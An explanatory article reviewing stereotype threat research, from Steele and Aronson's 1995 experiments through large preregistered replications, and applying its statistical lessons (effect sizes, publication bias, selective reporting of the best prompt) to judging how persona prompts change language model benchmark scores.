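# Stereotype Threat Replications and How to Judge Context Effects on Language Model Performance

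## What is stereotype threat, and what does it have to do with language models?

Stereotype threat is the risk of confirming a negative stereotype about one's own group. Psychologists have argued since the 1990s that this risk can lower people's scores on tests where the stereotype applies. For instance, a woman taking a mathematics test might do worse because she knows the stereotype that women are bad at mathematics. The idea became one of the most famous in social psychology, partly because a few sentences of instructions, or one extra question on a form, seemed enough to trigger the effect. Large replications, most of them studies of women and mathematics, have since found effects near zero.

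Researchers now make similar claims about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They add a few words to a question, for example telling the model that it is an expert or that someone's job depends on the answer, and report that its accuracy changes. Both lines of research are about context effects, which are changes in score caused by the words or circumstances around a task while the task itself stays the same. The cue is the added wording that the researcher is testing.

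### The 1995 experiments

The research began with *Stereotype Threat and the Intellectual Test Performance of African Americans* (Steele and Aronson, 1995), which reported four experiments on Black and White undergraduates at Stanford University. Steele and Aronson reasoned that a Black student taking a test of intellectual ability has to worry, as a White student does not, that a poor result will seem to confirm a stereotype. The student need not believe the stereotype, only know that it exists. They expected the worry to matter mostly when the test was frustrating, so they chose questions that only about 30% of earlier test-takers had got right, from study guides for the verbal part of the GRE, the American graduate admissions exam.

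In the first experiment, 114 students had half an hour to solve the same 30 verbal problems, but they read different descriptions of the test. Some read that it was a "genuine test of your verbal abilities and limitations". Others read that the study concerned the psychology of solving verbal problems, and the experimenter added that nobody would be evaluating their ability. A third group read the problem-solving description and was also asked to treat the test as a challenge. Afterwards, 65% of the students who had read the ability description thought the purpose was to evaluate their abilities, compared with 3% of those who had read only the problem-solving description and 11% of those asked to treat the test as a challenge.

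Black students who had read the ability description solved fewer problems than Black students who had read either of the other descriptions, and fewer than White students who had read the ability description. Both differences fit the theory, but it also makes a more specific prediction, an interaction in which the description affects Black students more than White students. In this experiment, the interaction fell well short of statistical significance (p < .19). It came closer (p < .08) when Steele and Aronson excluded the challenge groups.

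They therefore ran a second experiment with 40 women, ten for each combination of race and description. This time the interaction was clear (p < .01). Black women who had read the ability description also worked more slowly, spending 94 seconds on each of the first five questions, against 71 for Black women who had read the problem-solving description. They finished about 12 questions, while the others finished between 18 and 19. A later experiment used a different cue. All the students got the problem-solving description, but half of them first filled in a form whose last item asked for their race. Black students who answered that item did worse than Black students whose form left it out. Each group had eleven students. In groups this small, a few unusually strong or weak students can shift an average a lot, so the consistency across two kinds of cue is more persuasive than the size of any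 one difference.

### What the adjustment for SAT scores means

All the comparisons above use adjusted scores rather than the actual number of problems solved. The students had reported their earlier scores on the verbal section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, and Steele and Aronson adjusted for them using analysis of covariance. This method estimates how many problems each group would have solved if all the groups had the same average SAT score. The adjustment is sensible because students differ in verbal skill before they see a test description, and removing those differences makes the description's effect easier to see.

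The adjustment also makes "no difference" mean that the two groups differ by as much as their earlier SAT scores predicted. In the second experiment, the Black women had a mean SAT score of 603 and the White women 655. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 52 SAT points usually go with one extra problem solved, and that under the problem-solving description the White women solve twelve problems and the Black women eleven. The adjustment removes that one-problem difference, so a graph of the adjusted scores shows two equal bars even though the women still differ by one problem. If the Black women's adjusted scores are lower than the White women's under the ability description, the gap is larger than their SAT scores predicted.

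Many readers concluded instead that the whole Black-White score gap vanishes once the threat is gone. Sackett, Hardison and Cullen (2004), in *On Interpreting Stereotype Threat as Accounting for African American–White Differences*, found this mistake in a television documentary on the SAT and in a column by the American Psychological Association's executive director for science. Among other publications that compared the two groups, they found it in 14 of 16 popular articles, 10 of 11 journal articles and chapters, and 5 of 9 introductory textbooks. One textbook had reprinted the original graph but deleted the words about the SAT adjustment from its axis. Sackett and colleagues stressed that the original paper did not make the mistake. Steele and Aronson acknowledged in a 2004 reply that, without the adjustment, the Black students would still have scored lower than the White students when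 the threat was absent (quoted in Jussim, 2015, *Is Stereotype Threat Overcooked, Overstated, and Oversold?*).

The correction travelled slowly. Tomeh and Sackett (2022), in *On the Continued Misinterpretation of Stereotype Threat as Accounting for Black-White Differences*, checked 94 journal articles from 2005 to 2019 that compared the two groups, and 59 of them (62.8%) still got it wrong. The error had also reached briefs to the US Supreme Court in cases about university admissions. By contrast, all 56 articles in their sample that compared only Black students with Black students, across the two descriptions, reported the finding correctly. That is the comparison that isolates the cue, since the students in it differ only in what they read. (The adjustment has critics too: *Stereotype threat research and the assumptions underlying analysis of covariance* disputes that it suits this sort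 of experiment at all.)

### The same design with a language model

An experiment on prompts can have nearly the same structure. Suresh (2025), in *Two-Faced Social Agents*, gave the same 28 SAT mathematics questions to three of the strongest models of late 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and varied only the persona prompt, an instruction that tells a model who it is. An example is "You are Yoda", from *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), an early study of how such instructions affect reasoning. Suresh used 15 personas of low, middle and high socioeconomic status. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every question correctly with every persona. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 95.0% with the low-status personas and 91.1% with the high-status ones, the reverse of the pattern among human test-takers.

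The persona therefore corresponds to the test description in the 1995 experiments, and the SAT questions correspond to the GRE questions. This comparison of methods does not assume that a model feels threatened, or feels anything. Steele and Aronson explained their result by apprehension, but a model's output depends on all the text in its prompt, so changing that text can change the answers without any such state. Even with people, finding a score difference is separate from explaining it. In the second 1995 experiment, the groups differed in their scores but not in the anxiety they reported afterwards. People who study prompts can learn from psychology's experience with this design, including the ways it misled people.

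### A few terms, with numbers

Suresh's result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is useful for explaining the statistics because the same small gap looks quite different depending on how we express it.

The low-status personas averaged 95.0% and the high-status personas averaged 91.1%, a gap of 3.9 percentage points. Each of the 28 questions is worth about 3.6 points, so the low-status personas got roughly one more question right on average.

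Effect size, written d, is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their mean. In the SAT scores from 1995, for example, the groups were 52 points apart and the standard deviation was about 100, so d is roughly 0.5. In work on stereotype threat, a negative d means lower scores under threat. Tomeh and Sackett cite a review of more than 200 studies in which test-takers from minority groups scored on average 0.31 standard deviations lower under threat, or d = −0.31. For the one-question gap in Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores, Suresh reports d = 1.03, which is large by the usual conventions. The gap is small, but d is large because personas of the same status scored almost alike, with a standard deviation of about four percentage points. A reader who sees only d could easily imagine a much bigger change in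 what the model got right.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate is. The procedure for computing a 95% interval would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. The means and standard deviations for Suresh's five low-status and six high-status personas imply a 95% interval for the gap of about −1 to +9 percentage points. This interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with no difference, but also with a difference of two or three questions. The test across all three status groups was also not significant (p = 0.15). Suresh then repeated the test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 45 personas and 54 questions. The low-status personas again scored higher, and this time the difference was significant.

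A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for measuring and comparing models. MMLU, for example, has questions on many school and professional subjects. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) reports that personas made only "negligible and mostly random differences" to MMLU scores, although the models showed pronounced bias when asked for advice on salary negotiations.

A moderator is a condition that changes the size or direction of an effect. In that contrast, the moderator would be the kind of task. In Suresh's data it would be the model, since the personas changed one model's scores and left the other two at 100%. Test difficulty is another possible moderator, and Steele and Aronson chose such hard questions with it in mind. It could matter for language models too, because a mildly harmful cue may not change the score on questions that a model answers correctly with ease.

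### Three claims that need different evidence

Someone who reports a context effect may be claiming that a cue changed a particular score, that cues of this kind generally change scores, or that a cue changes capability. Discussions often fail to distinguish these claims, so evidence for the narrowest is treated as evidence for the broadest.

The claim that a cue changed this score covers only one set of questions, one model and one wording. To support it, a researcher has to rule out chance and faults in the measurement. A model can miss a question for reasons that have little to do with the skill under test. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists accidental instability in the generated text, ambiguous wording, and trouble with the software that extracts the answer. If a persona leads a model to phrase its answers differently, and the software then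 fails to recognise some of the correct ones, the cue will have lowered the score without making the model worse at mathematics.

To show that cues of this kind generally change scores, a study needs to test several of them. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with personas that describe the user, not the model, and conveyed each persona in six ways, using names, explicit statements and earlier conversations. Average answers were similar across the six, but the differences between groups of users varied enough that the choice of cue could change the conclusion about bias. In one example, the model Gemma 3 27B answered yes to a health question when the prompt contained nothing about the user. When the prompt stated the user's gender in the form "The user is …", the model answered yes only for a non-binary user. It answered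 yes only for the man when the prompt gave a name instead, and for everyone when the prompt included an earlier conversation. A researcher who tried only names would have reported a bias in favour of men, while one who tried only conversations would have reported none. Most of the study's tasks have no correct answer, so it provides little evidence about accuracy, but its results are still a reason not to rely on a single cue.

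Capability is harder, because one first has to say what it is. Here it means what a model can do under the conditions that suit it best, as distinct from its score on one run. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give a related account: a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks and take no position on whether models are agents. They identify the model with its parameters and architecture, and count the instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message among the background conditions of a test. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a more statistical definition. A capability is present if performance, averaged over a range of questions *q* and prompts *p*, stays above a baseline τ,

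$$\mathbb{E}_{q,p}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \geq \tau,$$

where *m* is the score of model *M*, and if it also survives minor rewording. The paper separates latent capabilities, which the right prompt or a direct intervention on the model's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which the model could acquire only through further training.

These definitions can disagree, because many bad prompts will lower an average over prompts but not performance under the best conditions. But under any of them, a lower score with one persona is weak evidence of a lower capability. The persona doesn't change the model's parameters, and if the model answers the same questions correctly without the persona, it could answer them all along. A cue that raises the score suggests that the earlier test underestimated the model. To argue that a capability is missing, a researcher would have to search for prompts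 that elicit it and find none, which takes much more work than comparing two prompts.

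## What did the large replications find?

The largest preregistered replications of stereotype threat, which concern women and mathematics, found effects close to zero. There is much less evidence on Black students, the group in the 1995 experiments. Researchers have planned a study of about 2,700 of them, but they do not appear to have reported results.

In preregistration, researchers publish a dated record of their hypotheses, methods and analyses before they have any data. This stops them from trying several analyses and reporting the most striking one. In a registered report, a journal also reviews and accepts the plan before data collection, so the journal publishes the study whatever the results.

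### A laboratory experiment repeated in several countries

In 2005, Johns, Schmader and Martens reported that women, but not men, underperformed on a mathematics test when the experimenter presented it as a measure of gender differences. Different instructions reduced the effect on women. The estimated effect was large (d = −0.82), but it came from only 45 women, and its 95% interval ran from −1.45 to −0.18, so the true effect could have been anywhere from small to very large.

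Stoevenbelt, Flore and colleagues had laboratories in the United States and Europe repeat the experiment for their *Registered Replication Report*. *De invloed van genderidentificatie op de relatie tussen stereotiepe bedreiging en wiskundeprestaties* (Gerbens, 2025), a Dutch bachelor's thesis on the same data, describes the procedure. Students came in small groups that included at least one man, and a recording of a man's voice introduced the task. In the threat condition, students heard that they would take a mathematics test of their abilities, and they stated their gender before it began. In the problem-solving condition, the recording did not mention mathematics or assessment, and students stated their gender afterwards. Students in a third condition heard the same description as the threat group but also learned what stereotype threat is and how it might affect them. All students had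 20 minutes for 30 mathematics questions from the GRE.

Among 822 women, the effect of threat was d = −0.006, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.14. This does not overlap with the original interval. The women scored lower than the men overall (d = −0.37), so the test was sensitive enough to show a moderate difference between groups. The threatening description did not significantly change that difference.

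These figures come from a version with eight replications and 1,502 participants. A later version has nine replications and 1,709 participants, according to *СТЕРЕОТИПЫ НЕ ВЛИЯЮТ НА ЖЕНСКУЮ УСПЕШНОСТЬ В МАТЕМАТИКЕ?*, a Russian commentary that quotes from it. The later version reached the same conclusion, that women in the threat condition scored no differently on average from the other women. Gerbens counts 1,275 women in the data, perhaps because the thesis compares the threat condition with both other conditions, while the 822 may include only one of those two. In the thesis, women in the threat condition did slightly better than the rest, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.12).

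*On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary on the 2026 report, calls it the most rigorous test of this effect to date. Schmader, one of the original authors, supplied the original materials and advised on the design, so the replication is unlikely to have failed because someone misunderstood the procedure. However, Stoevenbelt and colleagues assembled two new tests, one easier than the other, because they did not know how well the original questions would work outside the United States. They acknowledge that these tests may not have been hard enough to produce a threat effect. Many students also ran out of time, which makes the difficulty hard to judge.

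### Tests in classrooms and in a real competition

Because volunteers in a laboratory may not react as students do in school, Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018), in *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores*, ran a registered report in ordinary Dutch classrooms with 2,064 students, mostly 13 or 14 years old. Within each class, students received one of two introductions at random, stating either that boys and girls had not performed equally well on this test in a study four years earlier or that they had performed equally well.

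Flore and colleagues tried to test the theory under conditions where an effect was most likely to appear. They chose classes from the two highest levels of Dutch secondary school, because threat should mainly affect students who care about the subject. Girls and boys took the test in the same room, and students lost points for wrong answers, since earlier studies had linked both conditions to stronger effects.

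They also worked out in advance how many girls they needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, they would have needed 278 girls if every score were independent. But students in the same class tend to resemble each other, so each additional classmate provides less new information. The researchers allowed for this by multiplying the sample by a "design effect",

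$$1 + \rho\,(n-1) = 1 + 0.10 \times (25-1) = 3.4,$$

where *n* is the number of students in a class and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. The result was a target of 946 girls. This was cautious, because both introductions went to students in every class, so differences between classes largely cancel out.

The participants included 1,036 girls. After a correction for guessing, the girls who had read about a gender difference averaged 9.10 points out of 20, and the others averaged 9.31. The effect was d = −0.05, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.07. Even the lower end of that interval is only about 0.7 points on the test. For boys, d was −0.02.

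A study can also get a non-significant result because it missed a real effect, so Flore and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Their data were 28 times more probable if stereotype threat had no effect than if it lowered girls' scores.

They also checked whether the experiment might have missed an effect. Most students (84%) correctly remembered what the introduction had told them about boys and girls, and excluding those who had misread or forgotten it did not change the result. There was no effect on the ten hardest questions, among the 872 students who identified most strongly with mathematics, or among the girls who believed that boys usually do better at it. The sample is a weaker point because about 83% of the schools declined to take part, so the researchers used willing schools instead of selecting them at random as planned.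 The test also did not count towards a grade, and students answered around 60% of the questions correctly, so it was only moderately difficult.

Finnigan and Corker (2016) had already reached a similar result with 590 American women, in a preregistered replication of a 2012 experiment. They found that threat had no significant effect on mathematics scores, and that the effect did not depend significantly on whether the women were trying to avoid doing badly.

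Stricker and Ward had studied real exams much earlier. According to Replication Index's *Hidden Figures* (2017), they wanted to follow up the experiment in which Steele and Aronson asked students their race. They had some students state their ethnicity and gender before an exam and others afterwards. On an American calculus exam that can earn school students college credit, girls who answered these questions before the exam did worse than girls who answered them afterwards. Stricker and Ward considered the effect too small to matter in practice. Danaher and Crandall reanalysed the data and disagreed. They calculated that moving the questions to the end would allow more than 4,700 additional women to earn credit each year.

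Inglis and O'Hagan (2022), in *Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment*, thought this result particularly worth replicating because Stricker and Ward, who had argued that their own significant result was unimportant, had little reason to exaggerate it. The researchers ran a preregistered experiment during the UK's Junior Mathematical Challenge, an hour-long competition aimed mainly at pupils aged 11 to 13. High scorers win certificates and places in further rounds. Pupils stated their gender before seeing the problems on one version of the answer sheet, and afterwards on the other.

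The analysis covered 1,169 pupils, 719 of them girls. Girls who stated their gender first scored slightly higher than the other girls, 47.3 points against 45.0. The effect was d = 0.12 in the opposite direction from the prediction, and the sample size implies a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.27. The Bayes factor favoured a model without a threat effect by 8 to 1 when the rival model predicted fairly small effects, and by 46 to 1 when it predicted larger ones. The ratios differ because a result near zero is much stronger evidence against a theory that predicts a big effect than against one that predicts a small effect, so readers need to know what the rival model predicted to interpret a Bayes factor.

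The pupils came from only five schools, three of them selective, and a competition for young teenagers differs from a calculus exam. The cue was also subtle because, unlike the Dutch introduction, it did not mention any difference between boys and girls.

### Asian women and two opposing stereotypes

Shih, Pittinsky and Ambady (1999) studied Asian American women, who face a positive stereotype about mathematics as Asians and a negative one as women. Before a mathematics test, one group answered questions meant to remind them of their ethnicity, another answered questions meant to remind them of their gender, and a control group answered neutral questions. The women reminded of their ethnicity did best and those reminded of their gender did worst, but the three groups together had only 46 women. Two teams later repeated the experiment with the same test and a preregistered plan.

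Gibson, Losee and Vitiello (2014), in *A Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility*, tested 158 women from universities in the southeastern United States. In the full sample, women reminded of their ethnicity did better than those reminded of their gender by d = 0.27 (interval −0.11 to 0.65). Among the 127 women who knew both stereotypes, the difference was significant, at d = 0.53 (interval 0.09 to 0.97). The researchers had planned both analyses, which makes the subgroup result more credible than one found afterwards. However, most of the women did not report which stereotypes they knew until after the mathematics test. The reminders or the test itself may have influenced their answers, and therefore who was in the subgroup.

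This result is also hard to read as evidence of stereotype threat, because comparing a reminder of a positive stereotype with a reminder of a negative one cannot show whether the first helped or the second harmed. Testing for threat requires comparing the women reminded of their gender with the control group. Among the women who knew both stereotypes, that effect was d = −0.17, with an interval from −0.59 to 0.25.

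Moon and Roeder (2014), in *A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility*, followed the same protocol with 139 women at Berkeley. They found no significant difference between the groups in the full sample or among the 106 women who knew both stereotypes. But the control group did best this time, answering 50% of attempted questions correctly, compared with 46% for the women reminded of their ethnicity and 43% for those reminded of their gender. These averages imply a threat effect of about −0.4, with an interval from roughly −0.8 to zero. The experiment did not reproduce the original pattern, but it was too small to distinguish a substantial threat effect from none.

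### How large an effect is still possible?

The table compares women or girls under threat with those in a control condition. The interval for Inglis and O'Hagan and the figures for Moon and Roeder are calculations from the published results.

| Replication | Women or girls compared | Cue | d and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoevenbelt and colleagues | 822 | Description of the test | −0.006 (−0.15 to 0.14) |
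| Flore and colleagues | 1,036 | Statement that boys and girls score differently | −0.05 (−0.18 to 0.07) |
| Inglis and O’Hagan | 719 | Question about gender before the test | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.27) |
| Gibson and colleagues, women who knew both stereotypes | 87 | Questions related to gender | −0.17 (−0.59 to 0.25) |
| Moon and Roeder, full sample | 86 | Questions related to gender | about −0.4 (−0.8 to 0) |

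Flore and colleagues note that earlier reviews put the average effect on women's mathematics scores between 0.24 and 0.48 standard deviations. The three large studies rule out harm of that size for the cues and students they tested. Their precision-weighted average is about 0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.09. This average is only a rough guide, because it assumes that three quite different cues have the same effect.

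A very small effect remains possible. If threat lowered scores by 0.05 standard deviations, no teacher would notice it in a class, and none of these studies could reliably detect it. It could still push some students below a pass mark if hundreds of thousands took the exam. Danaher and Crandall cared about a small effect for this reason, and because moving a question on an answer sheet takes almost no effort.

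An average near zero could also result from opposite effects on different people, for example if threat made some girls anxious and others more determined. Flore and colleagues tested whether the effect depended on girls' mathematics anxiety or on how strongly they identified with mathematics or with their gender, and found no significant differences. This makes large opposite effects related to these traits less likely, but studies generally need more participants to detect a difference between subgroups than to detect an average effect.

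The Dutch results also show that the cue did not create the gap between boys and girls. Among students who had read that boys and girls do equally well, boys still averaged 10.7 points and girls 9.3. Girls may feel some threat in any mathematics test, whatever the introduction says, but an experiment that compares two introductions cannot detect a threat that is equally strong under both. A single test also cannot show whether years of hearing a stereotype affect how much girls study mathematics or whether they continue with it.

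### Race and other stereotypes

Evidence from other areas is scattered. Dolan (2018), in *Study fails to find any evidence of ‘stereotype threat’*, reports another null result for women, this time in cognitive control as well as mathematics. *The role of prevention focus under stereotype threat*, an entry in FORRT's replication catalogue, records a failed 2019 attempt to reproduce an effect on the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word that spells out a different colour. There are also new positive results. PsyPost's *White people may dance worse under stereotype threat* describes a new experiment in which White Americans scored lower on a rhythm game after being reminded of the stereotype that they have no rhythm. Because it was not a replication, it does not confirm an earlier result.

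Alston, Darity and colleagues ran the closest counterpart to the 1995 experiments on race and academic tests, at a historically Black university in Texas. Students answered 18 verbal GRE questions, some after a reminder of their race. The experimenter was either a Black woman or a White man, whom the researchers expected to be more threatening. Neither the reminder nor the experimenter significantly changed the number of correct answers.

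This result counts against the idea that a reminder of race lowers Black students' scores everywhere. It is less informative about universities like Stanford, where Steele and Aronson worked. Alston and colleagues suggest that a historically Black university may protect students from threat, because its faculty is more diverse and students see more successful people from their own group. "No significant difference" is also weaker evidence of no effect than a narrow confidence interval around zero, because the sample may have been too small to detect an effect.

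Stricker and Ward's experiments on real exams are also relevant to race, because their students also stated their ethnicity before or after the test. Flore and colleagues describe the threat effects in such high-stakes studies as absent or negligible. But a question on a form is a mild cue, and students may already feel threatened during an exam that matters to them.

A much larger test, *PSA005*, is under way. The Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of psychology laboratories, plans to recruit about 2,700 Black students for it at 27 sites in the United States. The project's page gives no results. Murphy, a co-author of the study, wrote in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated* in early 2026 that perhaps the largest test with Black students was still in progress, apparently meaning this one. Murphy also mentions a forthcoming registered meta-analysis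 in which effects on Black people's performance seem to persist while those on women's mathematics have weakened. The null results for women therefore may not apply to Black students, who face a stereotype about intelligence in general and not only about one school subject.

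## How can a small or absent effect look large in print?

Selective reporting could explain the gap between the earlier reviews and the large replications, even if no one invented data. In a small study, only a large estimate is statistically significant. Null results often stay unpublished, researchers sometimes choose an analysis after seeing the data, and those who test several cues may report only the one with the largest effect. Reporting results because they were large or significant leads to overestimates, a problem called effect-size inflation.

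### Small samples

In any experiment, the estimate of d depends partly on which people happen to land in which group. The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary over many repetitions. With 45 people in two groups, the size of the experiment by Johns, Schmader and Martens, the standard error for a small effect is

$$\mathrm{SE}(d) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{22}+\frac{1}{23}} \approx 0.30,$$

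where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups. An estimate is significant at the usual 5% level if it lies about two standard errors from zero, which here means a difference of about 0.60 standard deviations.

Now suppose that threat lowers scores by 0.14 standard deviations, the average that *Stereotype Threat Effects in Settings With Features Likely Versus Unlikely in Operational Test Settings* (Shewach, Sackett and Quint, 2019) reports for conditions like those of real admissions and employment tests. In a 45-person experiment, an estimate must exceed about 0.60 to be significant, so an experiment that estimates this effect correctly will not yield a significant result. In about 6 of every 100 experiments of this size, chance will push the estimate past 0.60 in the predicted direction. Researchers can then publish a significant effect, but the published estimate will be more than four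 times the true effect (0.60/0.14 ≈ 4.3). These six estimates would average about 0.73, roughly five times the true effect. Fewer than 1 in 100 experiments would find a significant effect in the wrong direction.

With a sample of 45 women, an estimate had to be large to reach significance, whether the true effect was moderate or tiny. The 2005 estimate of −0.82 is therefore weak evidence about the effect's size.

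Bigger samples reduce the problem. With the 822 women in the later replication, the standard error is about 0.07 and significance begins at about 0.14. If the true effect is 0.14, half of experiments this size will find a significant effect, and their estimates will average about 0.20. To detect the effect four times out of five, researchers would need about 1,600 people. Tests of language models have the same problem when they use few questions. If a model answers about 70% of questions correctly, and researchers test two prompts on different sets of 100 questions each, a difference must be at least about 13 percentage points to be significant.

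### Unpublished null results

Publication bias, the tendency of significant results to be published more often than null results, extends this inflation from single studies to whole literatures. In Quillette's *Lee Jussim Is Right to Be Skeptical About Stereotype Threat* (2020), the economist John List, whose own experiment failed to produce the effect, says researchers admit in private that they have trouble finding stereotype threat. Many shelve the experiment, he says, because they have seen ten papers that did find the effect and assume their own result must be wrong.

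This is one economist's impression, but ten successes may be weak evidence. If researchers ran 200 experiments on an effect that did not exist, about ten would be significant by chance, about five of them in the predicted direction. The ten papers are persuasive only if we know roughly how many attempts there were.

Selective publication can also exaggerate a real but small effect. Suppose 100 teams run the 45-person experiment and the true effect is again 0.14. Journals publish the six experiments with a significant effect in the predicted direction, and one in ten of the others. The published average will be about 0.35, two and a half times the true effect, even if every team analysed its data honestly.

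One way to look for this bias is to compare published studies with unpublished ones. *A Multiverse Meta-Analysis of Stereotype Threat for Women* (Schreier, 2025) combined 92 published and unpublished studies of women's performance in mathematics, science and engineering. The average effect was −0.21 in the published studies and −0.09 in the unpublished ones. Publication bias would produce this pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

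Schreier also found that the published effects shrank over time. The estimate for 2000 was −0.43, and it moved towards zero by about 0.018 a year, a rate that would bring it to zero around 2024. The unpublished studies showed no such trend. A real change in how women respond to threat should appear in both published and unpublished studies, so Schreier considers the difference more consistent with publication bias. But there were only 45 unpublished estimates, and the interval for their trend was wide enough to include the same decline.

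### Choosing an analysis after seeing the data

In *Can Stereotype Threat Explain the Gender Gap in Mathematics Performance and Achievement?*, Stoet and Geary (2012) reviewed attempts to reproduce the first well-known experiments on women and mathematics, by Spencer, Steele and Quinn (1999). They noticed that researchers sometimes calculated both the number and the percentage of correct answers, then reported whichever was significant in the text and abstract and put the other in a footnote. Some researchers relaxed the threshold for significance when a result fitted the hypothesis.

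The 1999 experiments also involved debatable choices. In one, Spencer and colleagues analysed only half of the test because the other half was too hard for almost everyone. In another, they excluded people who had finished a 20-minute test in five minutes, judging that they had not made a reasonable effort. Stoet and Geary estimated from a graph that about four women in the threat group had scored zero or less and stayed in the analysis. They were unsure whether excluding these women would have changed the result, but with only 17 or 18 women in the group, it might have.

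Each of these choices may be reasonable on its own. The trouble comes when researchers can try several and see which gives the result they hoped for. Two ways of scoring, two rules for excluding people and the option of adjusting for earlier test scores already allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 analyses. If these were independent and there was no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be

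$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34,$$

not 5%. Analyses of the same data tend to agree, so the real chance is lower than 34%, but it is still above 5%.

### The argument about adjusting for earlier scores

Adjusting for earlier mathematics scores, such as the SAT, seemed to matter a great deal. Stoet and Geary found 20 articles on adults that could have reproduced the 1999 result, and 11 of them did. Eight of the ten that adjusted succeeded, compared with three of the ten that did not. Across 19 of these studies, the average effect on women was −0.61 with adjustment and −0.17 without it. Only the first was significant, and the difference between them is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

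One objection to adjusting for earlier SAT scores is that the adjustment conflicts with the theory of stereotype threat. Analysis of covariance works properly only if the groups do not already differ on the earlier score for reasons connected with the effect under study. But according to the theory, an admissions test is a situation in which women feel threatened. If threat has already lowered their SAT scores, those scores understate what the women can do, and adjusting for them distorts the comparison with men.

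The method also assumes that earlier scores predict later ones equally well in every condition. Stereotype threat theory gives a reason to doubt this, because it predicts that threat does the most harm to people who care about the subject, who often have the highest earlier scores. *The uniformity of stereotype threat* (2022) tested this with the raw data of 3,357 people from stereotyped groups in 31 studies. Threat did not affect people with high earlier scores differently from people with low ones, and earlier scores were about as closely related to test performance under threat as without it. This removes one statistical worry but gives the theory little support, because the result would be the same if threat had no effect on anyone.

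Neither objection really explains the gap between −0.61 and −0.17, because these averages compare women with other women. The researchers assigned the women to conditions at random, so the groups' earlier scores should differ only by chance, and adjusting for those scores should make the comparison more precise without biasing it.

Part of the gap could come from the way d is calculated. Adjusting for earlier ability removes the variation in scores that it explains, which shrinks the standard deviation and so increases d. If earlier and later scores correlate at 0.7, for example, the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of about 0.71, and an effect of 0.17 becomes 0.24. Raising 0.17 to 0.61 would require a correlation of about 0.96, which is implausibly high for two different tests.

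The remaining explanations are that the studies differed in other ways, or that some researchers adjusted because the unadjusted result disappointed them. Stoet and Geary's data do not distinguish between them. Shewach and colleagues later found that an error in how researchers had analysed studies with such adjustments had biased estimates of the threat effect.

### Reporting the best of several cues

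Testing cues is slow with students but quick with language models, so a researcher can easily try a dozen prompts and report the best one. Suppose that 11 prompts are equally good. (EmotionPrompt, a well-known set of additions to prompts, has 11 emotional sentences.) Their measured scores will still differ by chance. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest score will be, on average, about 1.6 standard errors above the prompts' shared true mean. The gap would be about 0.6 standard errors with two prompts and 2.5 with 100.

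If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, its score on a 200-question test has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. The highest-scoring of the 11 prompts would score about 75% on average. A paper could report a five-point improvement over the true rate even though every prompt works equally well.

Independence is a strong assumption, because it would require each prompt to get its own random sample of questions. Researchers usually give all the prompts the same questions. If these happen to be easy, every score goes up together, and this shared luck does not help one prompt beat another. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two prompts, the expected excess becomes

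$$1.6 \times \mathrm{SE} \times \sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.75, the excess is half as large, or about 2.6 points in this example. It would disappear only if every prompt produced the same pattern of right and wrong answers. The researcher can also test the winning prompt on new questions, since luck on the original questions does not carry over.

Experiments on people offer similar choices when they include several tests or several versions of a cue. One of Stoet and Geary's 11 successful articles found the effect in only one part of its test, a set of number series. In Schreier's analysis, almost all the variation beyond sampling error was between estimates from the same study. For instance, five estimates from Seitchik's unpublished 2014 work ranged from −1.34 to +1.82. A researcher who could choose which of these to report could support opposite conclusions.

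### Five reviews of the evidence

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies and usually gives more weight to the precise ones. This reduces random error, but if the results are inflated, their average will be too.

Nguyen and Ryan (2008), in *Does stereotype threat affect test performance of minorities and women?*, concluded that threat lowered the scores of both minorities and women. On difficult tests, the effect was larger for minorities. Minorities did worst when the stereotype cue was moderately explicit, and women did worst when it was subtle. According to Schreier, the average effect for women was −0.21.

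When Grand, Ryan and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect of stereotype threat on women's mathematics scores in 2011, they played down the failure by citing Nguyen and Ryan's view that meta-analyses had already shown the effect to be robust. But a meta-analysis of published studies cannot establish robustness if those studies were published because they found the effect.

Stoet and Geary's 2012 review was much narrower. They required a mathematics test, random assignment and a comparison group of men, since a study of women alone cannot explain a gap between women and men. Few studies met these conditions, though hundreds of articles had cited the 1999 paper. Their count of successes is a crude measure because a small study will usually miss a small effect, so 3 successes out of 10 do not show that there was no effect.

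Flore and Wicherts (2015), in *Does stereotype threat influence performance of girls in stereotyped domains?*, analyzed studies of schoolgirls and found an average effect of −0.22. Replication Index (2015) counts 47 comparisons in their analysis. None of the moderators they tested was significant, but there were several signs of publication bias. They proposed a large replication to get a less biased estimate, and that proposal led to the registered report in Dutch classrooms.

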